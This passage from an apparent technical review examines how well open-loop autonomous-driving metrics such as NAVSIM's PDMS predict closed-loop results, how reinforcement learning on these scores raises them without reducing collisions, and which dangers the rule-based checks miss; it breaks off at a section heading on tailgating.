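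$$\text{Driving Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \times \prod_j p_{ij}$$

$\text{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty for one infraction. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a study by researchers at Bosch, collected published results for methods that their developers had tested on both benchmarks. Eight had complete results:

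| Method | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
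| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the PDMS and the Driving Score is 0.90. The Bosch team also calculated it for the parts of the PDMS:

| Measure | Rank correlation with the Driving Score |
|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Ego progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.59 |
| At-fault collisions | 0.45 |

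The analysis leaves out comfort because all eight methods score at least 99.9 on it. For comparison, the L2 error, which is the distance from the human's path, had a correlation of −0.36 with the Driving Score in an overlapping group of seven methods. A perfect prediction would give −1, because a smaller error is better. With seven methods, a correlation this weak can easily arise by chance.

The collision score is the weakest predictor partly because the methods hardly differ on it. Five of the eight score between 98.1 and 98.5. In *NAVSIM*, the collision score varied by 0.3 points between three training runs of TransFuser, so the order of these five methods could easily change if their developers trained them again. The correlation of 0.45 also depends heavily on SafeDrive, and rises to 0.67 without it. The result therefore doesn't show that collisions matter little in closed loop.

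The PDMS has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score in CARLA, but the Bosch team found the same correlation for a score made only of the drivable area and ego progress, with no collision check. The high correlation is therefore no evidence that the collision check in the PDMS predicts collisions in CARLA.

### The case of SafeDrive

SafeDrive is a planner that checks each possible trajectory for collisions and departures from the road. It has the best values of all eight methods for collisions, drivable area and time-to-collision. It ranks third on the PDMS but fifth on the Driving Score. No formula that rewards better values on the parts of the PDMS can fully reproduce the Driving Score ranking, because SafeDrive matches or beats Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on every part but has a lower Driving Score than both.

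The Bosch team attributes the drop to overcautious driving. A car that is slightly too slow loses perhaps 2% of its progress in a four-second test. On a longer route, it may miss a green light, wait for the next one, collect penalties for driving too slowly and run out of time. Reactive traffic can also leave a hesitant car stuck waiting for a gap. The team therefore suggests adding a penalty for slow driving to NAVSIM.

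The study's data don't fit this explanation well. On NAVSIM, SafeDrive makes more progress than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two methods that move ahead of it in the CARLA ranking. Bench2Drive also calculates the Driving Score in two ways. Under the original CARLA rules, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.7. The version in the table above removes these penalties, reports speed separately as Efficiency, and allows more time for the route. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under the original rules and 73.9 under the version in the table.

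SafeDrive may have run out of time or got stuck, but the published totals don't show it. It may also have learned to drive less well in CARLA than on NAVSIM. The case for penalising slowness is stronger in NAVSIM anyway, because the PDMS penalises a car that never moves so little.

Under either set of rules, the Driving Score combines safety with the ability to finish a route, so predicting it well isn't the same as predicting safety. A planner that completes every route but hits one vehicle on each scores 60, while one that stops safely halfway along every route scores 50. The original rules also penalize hitting a vehicle only a little more than driving too slowly, multiplying the score by 0.6 and 0.7 respectively.

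### How firm is the correlation of 0.90?

With only eight methods, the correlations are imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. For the collision term, it runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so we cannot conclude that progress predicts the Driving Score better than collisions do. Closed-loop results in CARLA also vary by about 5 points when the same model drives with different random seeds, and most published scores come from a single run.

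The two scores in a pair may also come from different trained networks, even though the Bosch team checked that each method had a consistent configuration on both benchmarks. For example, Sun and colleagues trained SparseDriveV2 on NAVSIM's recordings of real streets for one benchmark and describe a separate set-up for the other. A correlation between methods shows that designs that work well on NAVSIM tend to work well in CARLA after suitable training, but it doesn't show whether a particular trained planner will drive safely.

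Many methods also have several published PDMS values, depending on the size of the network that processes the images. The study uses 89.3 for VADv2 and 93.5 for DriveSuprim, but versions with a smaller network score 80.9 and 89.9 in a comparison by Sun and colleagues. Substituting these two values lowers the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.55. The smaller versions aren't necessarily the right match for the CARLA results, but the correlation clearly depends on which versions are used.

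Newer results can also change the rank correlation. *DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner in which a vision-language model maintains several interpretations of the scene, for example that a pedestrian is or isn't about to cross. Its PDMS of 81.0 is lower than that of any of the eight methods, but its Driving Score of 81.4 would put it third. Adding it to the eight lowers the rank correlation to 0.58.

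One unusual planner does not refute a general tendency. The two scores moved together when Shi and colleagues changed their own system to use a single interpretation of the scene instead of several, which gave a PDMS of 78.2 and a Driving Score of 68.5. The comparison with UniAD is more troubling. UniAD has a slightly higher PDMS than DriveMind but a Driving Score 36 points lower, so choosing between them by PDMS would mean picking the planner that drives far worse in CARLA.

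The DriveMind results also weaken the idea that caution explains a low Driving Score. The version with several interpretations drove more slowly, with an Efficiency of 115 compared with 135, but its Driving Score was 13 points higher.

### NAVSIM-trained planners in HUGSIM

A planner trained on NAVSIM can drive in HUGSIM without retraining, because HUGSIM reconstructs recorded street scenes in 3D and renders what the cameras would see from wherever the car goes. Its scenes come from four other datasets, and its 345 scenarios range from easy to extreme. Its main score, the HD-Score, combines the share of the route that the car completes with checks on collisions, time-to-collision, comfort and whether the car stays in the drivable area.

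In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) trained their camera-based planner DrivoR only on NAVSIM, then ran it in HUGSIM. Before testing, they had to correct errors in the simulator's code, including one that passed the wrong heading to the car's controller. They also retested the other planners with the corrected code.

| Planner | PDMS | Route completed (%) | HD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
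| LTF | 83.8 | 38.9 | 23.7 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 49.8 | 35.7 |

The PDMS ranks the two planners correctly, but it is a misleading measure of how well DrivoR drives. DrivoR has a PDMS of 93.7, only about 1 point below the human driver's 94.8, yet it completes half of the route on average in HUGSIM. Its HD-Score is 73.3 in the easy scenarios, 34.6 in the medium ones and 18.8 in the hard ones.

The drop between the two tests doesn't measure the effect of closed-loop driving alone, because HUGSIM's scenes, cameras and rendered images are also new to the planner, and its harder scenarios are designed to be difficult. But a planner on a real road must also handle unfamiliar places and difficult traffic, and the PDMS doesn't indicate how much worse it may do there.

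Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, provide a better test of the second stage in NAVSIM v2. They trained versions of DrivoR by self-play, in which the planner under training controls every vehicle in a simple simulated world, and then adapted the image-processing part to real photographs. Their comparison includes versions trained on human driving, one of which also learned from extra simulated data from the SimScale project. The full DrivoR proposes 64 trajectories and chooses among them, while the simpler "DrivoR-Reg" proposes only one.

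| Planner | First stage | Second stage | EPDMS | HD-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR-Reg, human driving | 65.2 | 38.4 | 25.5 | 20.7 |
| DrivoR-Reg, self-play | 60.9 | 45.5 | 29.5 | 33.2 |
| DrivoR, human driving | 80.9 | 59.4 | 48.3 | 35.7 |
| DrivoR, human driving and SimScale | 84.2 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 38.1 |
| DrivoR, self-play | 77.8 | 63.5 | 50.1 | 38.5 |

Self-play raised the HD-Scores of both designs, by 12.5 points for DrivoR-Reg and 2.8 for DrivoR. It also raised their second-stage scores but lowered their first-stage scores, so a developer with only the first stage would have rejected both improvements. Over the five planners, the rank correlation with the HD-Score is 0.6 for the first stage and 0.9 for the second. These results, from planners that use cameras, support Cao and colleagues' claim that shifted start points give information about closed-loop driving that a single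 plan from the human's position does not.

Five versions of one planner are a small sample, and the HD-Score again contains many of the same checks as the EPDMS. The row for DrivoR trained on human driving may also combine scores from two networks. Kirby and colleagues found that longer training raised the PDMS but lowered the EPDMS on a validation set of seven scenes, so they trained one version for 25 passes through the data to use on NAVSIM v1 and HUGSIM, and another for 10 passes to use on NAVSIM v2.

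The EPDMS also failed to predict a large difference between self-play and human training in the most extreme HUGSIM scenarios, where other vehicles try to cause collisions. The self-play version of DrivoR has a higher EPDMS than the version trained on human driving, but its HD-Score in these scenarios is 21.6, compared with 32.5 for the human-trained version. Rowe and colleagues watched the simulations and found that the human-trained version tends to drive fast and so happens to escape the attacking vehicles, while the self-play version gives way and often gets stuck.

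Across all HUGSIM scenarios, the first planner collided at an average speed of 5.3 m/s and the self-play version at 2.0 m/s. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a crash at the higher speed involves about seven times as much energy. The two planners' overall HD-Scores differ by less than 3 points.

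## What happens when planners are trained to maximise the score?

Training a planner on a score usually raises the score. In most published comparisons, the trained planner leaves the road less often but causes about as many collisions as before, and sometimes more. This is possible because a small gain in progress can offset a collision in the score formulas.

### How much progress offsets a collision?

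Suppose a planner has a CLS of 93, and a change in its driving causes one more at-fault collision with a vehicle or person per 100 scenarios. That scenario now scores 0 instead of about 93, so the planner's average falls by 0.93 points. Progress has a weight of 5/16 in the CLS, so the planner recovers the loss if its average progress rises by

$$\frac{0.93}{5/16} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

for example from 92% to 95% of the human's distance. In the PDMS the weight is 5/12, and at the same score a rise of about 2.2 points is enough.

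The calculation assumes that the lost scenario would have had an average score, that the planner makes the extra progress in the other 99 scenarios, and that nothing else changes. It also assumes that the planner can still gain progress, which the scores cap at 100%. PDM-Closed averages 92 for progress on Val14, so a planner with the same average could gain at most 8 points, which would offset two or three additional collisions per 100 scenarios.

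A planner that makes the extra progress without the collision scores higher still, so the formula doesn't make crashing worthwhile in itself. But training can still push a planner towards riskier driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) first rewarded its nuPlan planners for distance along the route and ended the drive at any collision. A planner that finished its route before the 15 seconds were over could then crash without losing any reward, and the planners learned to drive aggressively, with less emphasis on avoiding collisions. *CaRL* then reserved 60% of the total reward for lasting until the end of the scenario.

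### How planners optimise the score

PDM-Closed already chose its trajectories with a close copy of the closed-loop score. Learned planners now optimise the scores in three main ways.

One approach is to predict the score. Hydra-MDP, a planner from 2024, chooses from a fixed list of possible trajectories. According to *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it learns from both the human's path and the simulator's rule-based checks. Separate outputs of the network estimate how similar each trajectory is to the human's path and how it would do on each check. The planner then drives the trajectory with the best combined estimate. The planner's choice is only as good as these estimates. In *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a planner called AdaThinkDrive proposed four trajectories per scene. Always picking the one with the highest true PDMS would have raised the planner's score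 from 90.3 to 93.0, but picking with the paper's learned model of the score raised it only to 90.5.

Another way is reinforcement learning with the PDMS as the reward. Developers usually start from a planner trained by imitation. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the planner generates several trajectories for the same scene, and the simulator gives each a reward $r_i$. The training software compares each reward with the rest of the group:

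$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes trajectories with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all the trajectories in a group score the same, the planner learns nothing from the scene.

The third way is reinforcement learning in nuPlan's closed loop or with a reward modelled on the CLS. Jaeger and colleagues used it to train CaRL, and other researchers used it to train a planner called Plan-R1.

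These methods have raised NAVSIM scores to match the human drivers' score. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a released version of DrivoR had a PDMS of 94.8 on navtest, and the same planner with an added search step, TOAD, had 94.9. The recorded human drivers had 94.6. But a planner can outscore the human drivers only on progress, because they have nearly perfect scores on everything else in NAVSIM's filtered scenes.

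Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, used a planner trained on the score to raise the PDMS of the human driver's own trajectories from 94.7 to 95.5. The PDMS rose because progress increased from 87.4 to 89.6, while the safety checks stayed at 100.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of such methods, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that NAVSIM scores are now so close together that small differences are hard to interpret. Three of the planners they list have results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Of these, EvaDrive has by far the highest PDMS, 94.9, but a Driving Score of only 65.0. AutoVLA has the lowest PDMS, 89.1, and the highest Driving Score, 78.8.

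### Higher scores with as many collisions

CaRL is a network of about 2 million parameters that receives a bird's-eye drawing of the scene. Its basic reward at each step is

$$r_t = \text{RC}_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

$\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. The factors $p_t$ reduce the reward for lesser faults such as speeding. The drive ends if the car collides or leaves the road, and $T$ is an extra deduction for the worst violations.

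To get the highest possible CLS, Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version with a reward closer to the official formula. Instead of multiplying progress by the factors for time-to-collision, comfort and speed, they added these terms to progress in nuPlan's ratio of 5:5:4:2. They also doubled the training to a billion steps. On Val14 with non-reactive traffic, the planners compare as follows:

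| Planner | CLS-NR | At-fault collisions | Drivable area | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 98.12 | 99.64 | 92.14 | 95.08 |
| CaRL | 91.25 | 97.36 | 99.28 | 94.44 | 89.09 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | 93.87 | 97.23 | 100.00 | 96.14 | 97.14 |

In reactive traffic, the tuned CaRL scores 93.12 and PDM-Closed 92.13. It was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both traffic modes, but its collision value is lower than PDM-Closed's in both. If every collision received the full penalty, the non-reactive values would correspond to collisions in about 31 of the 1,118 scenarios for the tuned CaRL and 21 for PDM-Closed. A difference of ten scenarios may be chance, but the higher CLS clearly doesn't come from fewer collisions. The extra progress is worth 1.25 points, more than the non-reactive lead of 1.03.

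Tuning CaRL for the score raised its CLS-NR by 2.6 points but left its collision value almost unchanged. Comfort contributed about 1 point of the gain. However, the tuned car was better at staying on the road and never left the drivable area.

Part of CaRL's advantage may also come from the controller. CaRL outputs acceleration and steering directly, while PDM-Closed outputs a trajectory that nuPlan's standard controller follows imperfectly. Jaeger and colleagues found that the human driver's recorded path scores 93.5 when the standard controller follows it and 96.2 when a more accurate one does.

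The paper does not recommend the tuned reward for general use. A car that stands still gets the maximum score for time-to-collision, speed and comfort, so training can get stuck on a planner that never drives. This rarely happens in nuPlan, because the car starts at the human's speed and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. In preliminary tests in CARLA, where the traffic reacts, the reward made the planner worse.

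An older CARLA reward, from a planner called Roach, had a similar weakness. It gave points for standing still at a red light, so planners sometimes learned to wait at green lights for the next red one.

Zhu and colleagues found much the same with Plan-R1, which they tested on Val14 before and after reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Non-reactive: before | After | Reactive: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
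| CLS | 85.5 | 88.9 | 81.0 | 87.7 |
| At-fault collisions | 95.6 | 95.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| Time-to-collision | 90.1 | 90.2 | 88.8 | 90.2 |
| Drivable area | 94.2 | 98.4 | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Progress | 90.8 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 89.5 |

The changes in collisions and time-to-collision could all be due to chance, though the data also fit a real improvement of up to 2 points in reactive traffic. Plan-R1's reward gave progress a weight of only 1/10, compared with 5/16 in the CLS, so a heavy emphasis on progress can't explain why collisions didn't decrease.

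The ride also became slightly rougher. Average peak longitudinal jerk, which is how quickly acceleration changes, rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ in non-reactive traffic. Both values are far below nuPlan's limit of 4.13 m/s³, so the comfort measure hardly changed, and a passenger probably wouldn't be bothered by such a small increase.

### Higher scores with more collisions

The clearest case of a rising score with more collisions comes from Shang and colleagues. They trained the same network, which chooses among 8,192 trajectories, with different training signals and tested it on navtest:

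| Training signal | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the human | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| PDMS | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

Training the planner to maximise the PDMS instead of matching the human's path raised its score by 4.7 points, but the shortfall in the collision value almost doubled, from 2.4 to 4.7 points. The planner also came too close to other road users more often. Its gains from staying on the road and making progress outweighed both losses. Shang and colleagues describe its driving as aggressive.

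The weighting of progress doesn't fully explain this result, because the planner trained on both signals has fewer collisions and a higher PDMS. The planner trained on the PDMS alone therefore failed to maximise it. That planner probably could not reliably distinguish safe trajectories from unsafe ones, and without the human's path as a guide it chose faster ones.

Chen and colleagues' results show a smaller effect of the same kind. They trained two vision-language models, which process both images and text, to drive by imitation and then with the PDMS as the reward. In a further version, they added rewards for obeying instructions and traffic law:

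| Planner | Training | NC | DAC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | imitation | 97.5 | 89.7 | 74.9 | 80.8 |
| | PDMS reward | 96.9 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| | PDMS, instructions and law | 97.4 | 91.3 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | imitation | 98.3 | 93.7 | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| | PDMS reward | 97.9 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 87.9 |
| | PDMS, instructions and law | 98.1 | 95.6 | 84.5 | 88.4 |

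The PDMS reward lowered the collision value of both planners, by 0.6 and 0.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and repeating a run can shift this value by a few tenths of a point, so neither drop is convincing alone. Together with the much larger drop that Shang and colleagues found, they suggest that the PDMS is a risky training signal when nothing else restrains the planner.

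### What the score does not register

A planner can also get worse in ways that the formula leaves out. Zhu and colleagues tested released versions of seven planners on about 12,000 navtest scenes, each before and after its developers had optimised it for the score. Five of the planners were trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Of these, Qwen-Drive, NoRD and two sizes of ReCogDrive build on vision-language models, while DiffusionDrive generates trajectories by gradually removing noise. The other two are GTRS-Dense, which was trained to predict the score, and TOAD, which is DrivoR with the added search.

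| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 84.2 → 85.9 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
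| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 71.5 → 81.2 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| GTRS-Dense | 89.3 → 90.3 | 87.6 → 87.9 | 98.5 → 98.1 | 87.5 → 86.6 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 94.8 → 94.9 | 89.3 → 89.0 | 96.9 → 96.5 | 84.9 → 84.0 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

The EPDMS here is the single-stage version. Heading jitter adds up how much the direction of the planned path wobbles from point to point.

Lane keeping became worse in six of the seven planners. Driving direction became worse in at least five, and Qwen-Drive's small drop could be chance. Only the EPDMS counts these two measures. Under it, the gains of DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense shrink to amounts that could be chance, and TOAD's score falls slightly. Most of the declines are small, but a planner can gain 2 to 4 points of PDMS while keeping to its lane less well.

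Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of trajectories in 37 real scenes to show that the PDMS ignores wrong-way driving. One trajectory in each pair followed the route, and the other ran parallel to it at the same speed, 1.75 or 3.5 metres to the side. They kept only pairs in which the second trajectory went against the traffic but matched the first on collisions, drivable area, progress, time-to-collision and comfort. The wrong-way trajectories went an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet the average difference in PDMS within each pair was 0.002 points out of 100. If driving direction had been a penalty factor, as it is in the EPDMS, the difference would have been about 80 points.

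TOAD's search shows the same gap. It generates many variations of a trajectory and repeatedly concentrates on those with the highest predicted PDMS. On navhard, one round of search raised the top candidate's true PDMS by 0.8 points but lowered its driving-direction value from 94 to 91. TOAD's actual driving was less bad than that candidate's, because TOAD also penalises discomfort and distance from the original plan and so doesn't always drive the top candidate.

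The jitter instead arises because the software scores the car's simulated motion, which the controller has already smoothed, so the planner had almost no incentive to produce smooth plans. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans of the optimised DiffusionDrive, they removed 70% or more of the jitter and changed the PDMS by less than 1 point.

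### Gains that depend on the controller

A wobbly plan does no harm if the controller always smooths it out, but it could be dangerous in a car that follows it more closely. Zhu and colleagues tested this in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. They used 288 difficult scenes, which the simulator's developers had collected from another planner's failures on navtest. The planners drove for four seconds and replanned every half second.

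In one condition, NAVSIM's usual controller and vehicle model moved the car. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly where the plan said it would be after half a second, at the planned speed. The table gives the PDMS before and after optimisation:

| Planner | Controller: before | After | Playback: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58.0 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 45.2 |
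| ReCogDrive-8B | 62.8 | 78.6 | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 | 64.8 | 51.6 | 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 | 91.6 | 76.1 | 85.4 |

Both versions of ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive improved with the controller and got much worse under playback. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 under playback. In an earlier playback test, it raised the number of scenes with at-fault collisions from 11 to 72.

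The problem occurs when the planner replans repeatedly. When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, the optimised version scored almost the same with the controller as with playback. With replanning under playback, 83% of its plans included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead, but by then a new plan had replaced the old one, usually with a higher speed. In 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment. In one of these scenes, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s and left the road at a junction.

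Playback is less realistic than the controller, since no real car follows a plan exactly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that working well with its controller is not a flaw in a planner. The scenes are also much harder than ordinary driving. The result still matters because nuPlan and NAVSIM test trajectory planners with the same kind of controller. A developer who installed such a planner in a car with a different controller could not assume the improvement would carry over.

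Most of the gains also disappeared in NAVSIM v2's two-stage test, which uses the usual controller. On the 450 real navhard scenes, reinforcement learning had raised the PDMS of ReCogDrive-2B, ReCogDrive-8B and Qwen-Drive by 10.5, 7.9 and 6.3 points. Their two-stage EPDMS changed by −0.8, −0.8 and +0.3 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The loss came mostly from lower comfort scores. The planners still left the road less often, but their successive plans were less consistent, and in the first stage the extended comfort value fell from about 80 to between 20 and 34 out of 100. NoRD, however, kept a gain of 7.9 points.

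### Higher scores with safer driving

Optimising the score often makes planners better at staying on the road, which is one part of safety. Plan-R1 left the drivable area in about 6% of non-reactive scenarios before reinforcement learning and in less than 2% afterwards. In WorldEngine, ReCogDrive-2B's drivable-area score rose from 66 to 91 with the usual controller.

NoRD improved most consistently. Its PDMS, driving direction, lane keeping and jitter all got better, and its collision value in the second stage on navhard rose by 2.4 points. It also had the most room for improvement, since its PDMS before optimisation was 73.8, more than 12 points below the next lowest of the seven. After optimisation, its PDMS was still lower than the others' had been before.

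NoRD's progress value rose by 9 points, although its plans became slightly slower and shorter. The increase came mainly from fewer violations, because the PDMS counts progress as zero in any scene where the car leaves the road or receives the full collision penalty. NoRD avoided these violations in 92% of scenes, up from 82%, and its average progress in those scenes hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues provide evidence from a score that the planner was not trained on. They trained InternVL3-8B on Bench2Drive's recordings, by imitation and then with three kinds of reward, and let it drive in closed loop in CARLA:

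| Training | Driving Score | Success rate (%) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| PDMS as estimated by a learned model | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| PDMS, instructions and law | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

A route counts as a success if the car finishes it in time without a traffic violation. Training with the PDMS as the reward raised the success rate from 14.5% to 25%, so some of what the planner learned carried over to closed-loop driving with reactive traffic. However, three quarters of the routes still failed, and the results do not list collisions separately. Comfort fell by about two thirds, which is consistent with the PDMS giving full marks to any ride within its comfort limits.

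### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to add the missing behaviour to the score. One version of TOAD searches for trajectories with a high predicted EPDMS, which includes driving direction. The search raised the driving-direction value slightly, from 99.3 to 99.4 on the real navhard scenes and from 93.7 to 93.9 on the rendered ones. Replacing the pass-or-fail comfort measure with a graded one has less effect on jitter, because the controller has already smoothed the motion. The optimised DiffusionDrive kept at least 65% of its lead over the original under each of the three graded measures that Zhu and colleagues tried.

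Chen and colleagues added two rewards to the PDMS. The instruction-following reward is 1 if the trajectory ends within a set sideways distance of the human's, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to penalise a car that safely drives straight on when it should have turned. The legality reward is 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. A large vision-language model labelled the training examples, and a smaller one learned to give both rewards from the front camera image.

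With these additions, the collision values of InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B recovered half or more of what they had lost under the PDMS reward, and progress fell slightly. Neither planner became safer than it had been after imitation training. AdaThinkDrive's collision value rose from 98.2 to 98.6. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the planners ran red lights, so the effect on legality is unknown.

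Shang and colleagues' remedy, DriveDPO, combines the score with human driving. In the first phase, the network learns to give each trajectory $a$ a probability proportional to

$$\text{Sim}(a)^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}(a)$$

where Sim measures similarity to the human's path. A trajectory with a PDMS of zero gets practically no probability, however human it looks. Among equally good trajectories, the planner prefers the more human one.

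The second phase uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from the training of language models. The software draws 1,024 trajectories from the planner's own distribution and forms a pair. The preferred trajectory $a_w$ has the highest combined value. The rejected one $a_l$ is the closest to the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3, so it looks human but is dangerous. Training then reduces

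$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the planner's current probability for a trajectory, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference version of the planner, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The value falls as the planner shifts probability from the rejected trajectory to the preferred one.

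This phase raised the PDMS from 88.8 to 90.0 and the collision value from 97.9 to 98.5. Rejecting the trajectory with the lowest combined value instead gave only 89.3, presumably because the planner already avoided obviously bad trajectories. Both collision values are better than the 97.6 from imitation alone, so here the score and the safety checks improved together, though those checks are part of the PDMS. The finished planner also has a Driving Score of 62.0 on Bench2Drive, but Shang and colleagues did not test the earlier versions there, so it isn't clear how much the preference phase helps in closed loop.

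Lian and colleagues train one network to imitate human driving and a separate one, by reinforcement learning, to improve a given trajectory with small shifts, such as a little further left or slower. The second network trains on human trajectories, but in use it adjusts the imitation network's output. A third network estimates which version will score best, and the planner keeps the original if it predicts no improvement. The system reaches a PDMS of 91.2.

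The human's path is an imperfect reference. Lian and colleagues found recordings in which the human drove on the wrong side of the road or turned left against a red light. In scenes where the human's EPDMS was below 80, their method raised the average from 50.0 to 60.8, mainly through better lane keeping and fewer red-light violations, but extended comfort fell from 56.6 to 49.3.

Keeping a planner close to human trajectories or to its original plan also does not guarantee that its gains will hold when the controller changes. NoRD limits the planner to a fixed vocabulary taken from human trajectories, and TOAD penalises it for leaving its original plan. Both kept their gains in WorldEngine. But Qwen-Drive's reward also included closeness to the human's path, and it lost more than any other planner under playback.

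## Which dangers do the rule-based checks miss?

In nuPlan's closed-loop simulation, a car can run a red light, drive three metres behind the car in front or cause a rear-end crash without breaking any of the rules used to score it. Some planners also lose points unfairly because a simulated car or pedestrian did something that no real one would do. The standard scenarios contain few of the unusual situations in which a planner that normally scores above 90 can fall below 50.

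### Braking for no reason

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 13 m/s on a clear road with another car close behind. Halfway through a 15-second scenario, it brakes to a halt for no reason, the car behind hits it, and it stays stopped. The score does not count the crash, because under its rules being hit from behind is never the ego vehicle's fault, and the time-to-collision check ignores road users behind it. If the ego vehicle brakes smoothly at 4 m/s², it also stays just within the comfort limit. It loses points only for progress, because it covers about 61% of the distance that a human would have covered at a steady 13 m/s. Its CLS is therefore about 88 out of 100.

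The rule exists because replayed cars cannot brake for the ego vehicle. Without it, any planner that drove more slowly than the human would risk a score of zero. In reactive traffic, a car that follows the IDM formula has no reaction time and can brake harder than its comfortable limit, so it will usually stop in time. A human driver who needs a second to react travels 13 metres before braking. Neither replayed nor reactive traffic can therefore show whether a real driver would have crashed.

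### Red lights and stop signs

The CLS and the first PDMS have no check for traffic lights or stop signs. At a junction where the human driver waited at a red light, a planner that drives straight through can score 100, provided that it doesn't hit or nearly hit anyone.

A red-light check is difficult partly because nuPlan's traffic-light labels are often wrong. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared the inferred light states with about 1,000 frames that they had labelled by hand, and found that only 68.7% were correct. A standard camera-based detector was correct for 66.4% of the lights it could see. The labels also treat amber as green and mark a lane as "unknown" if no cars were observed in it. A check based on this data would often penalise the wrong planner, as the NAVSIM team found when it tried one.

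Stop signs should be easier to check, because nuPlan's maps mark the areas where a vehicle may have to stop. But without a check, developers have little incentive to teach a planner about signs. *Problem Statement*, from a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, describes this gap in RAP, a planner that does well on standard benchmarks. RAP's training uses simplified drawings of street scenes that leave out traffic signs. The team found that the part of the network that processes camera images registers a sign, but the part that plans the trajectory doesn't use that information.

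### Tailgating and jaywalkers

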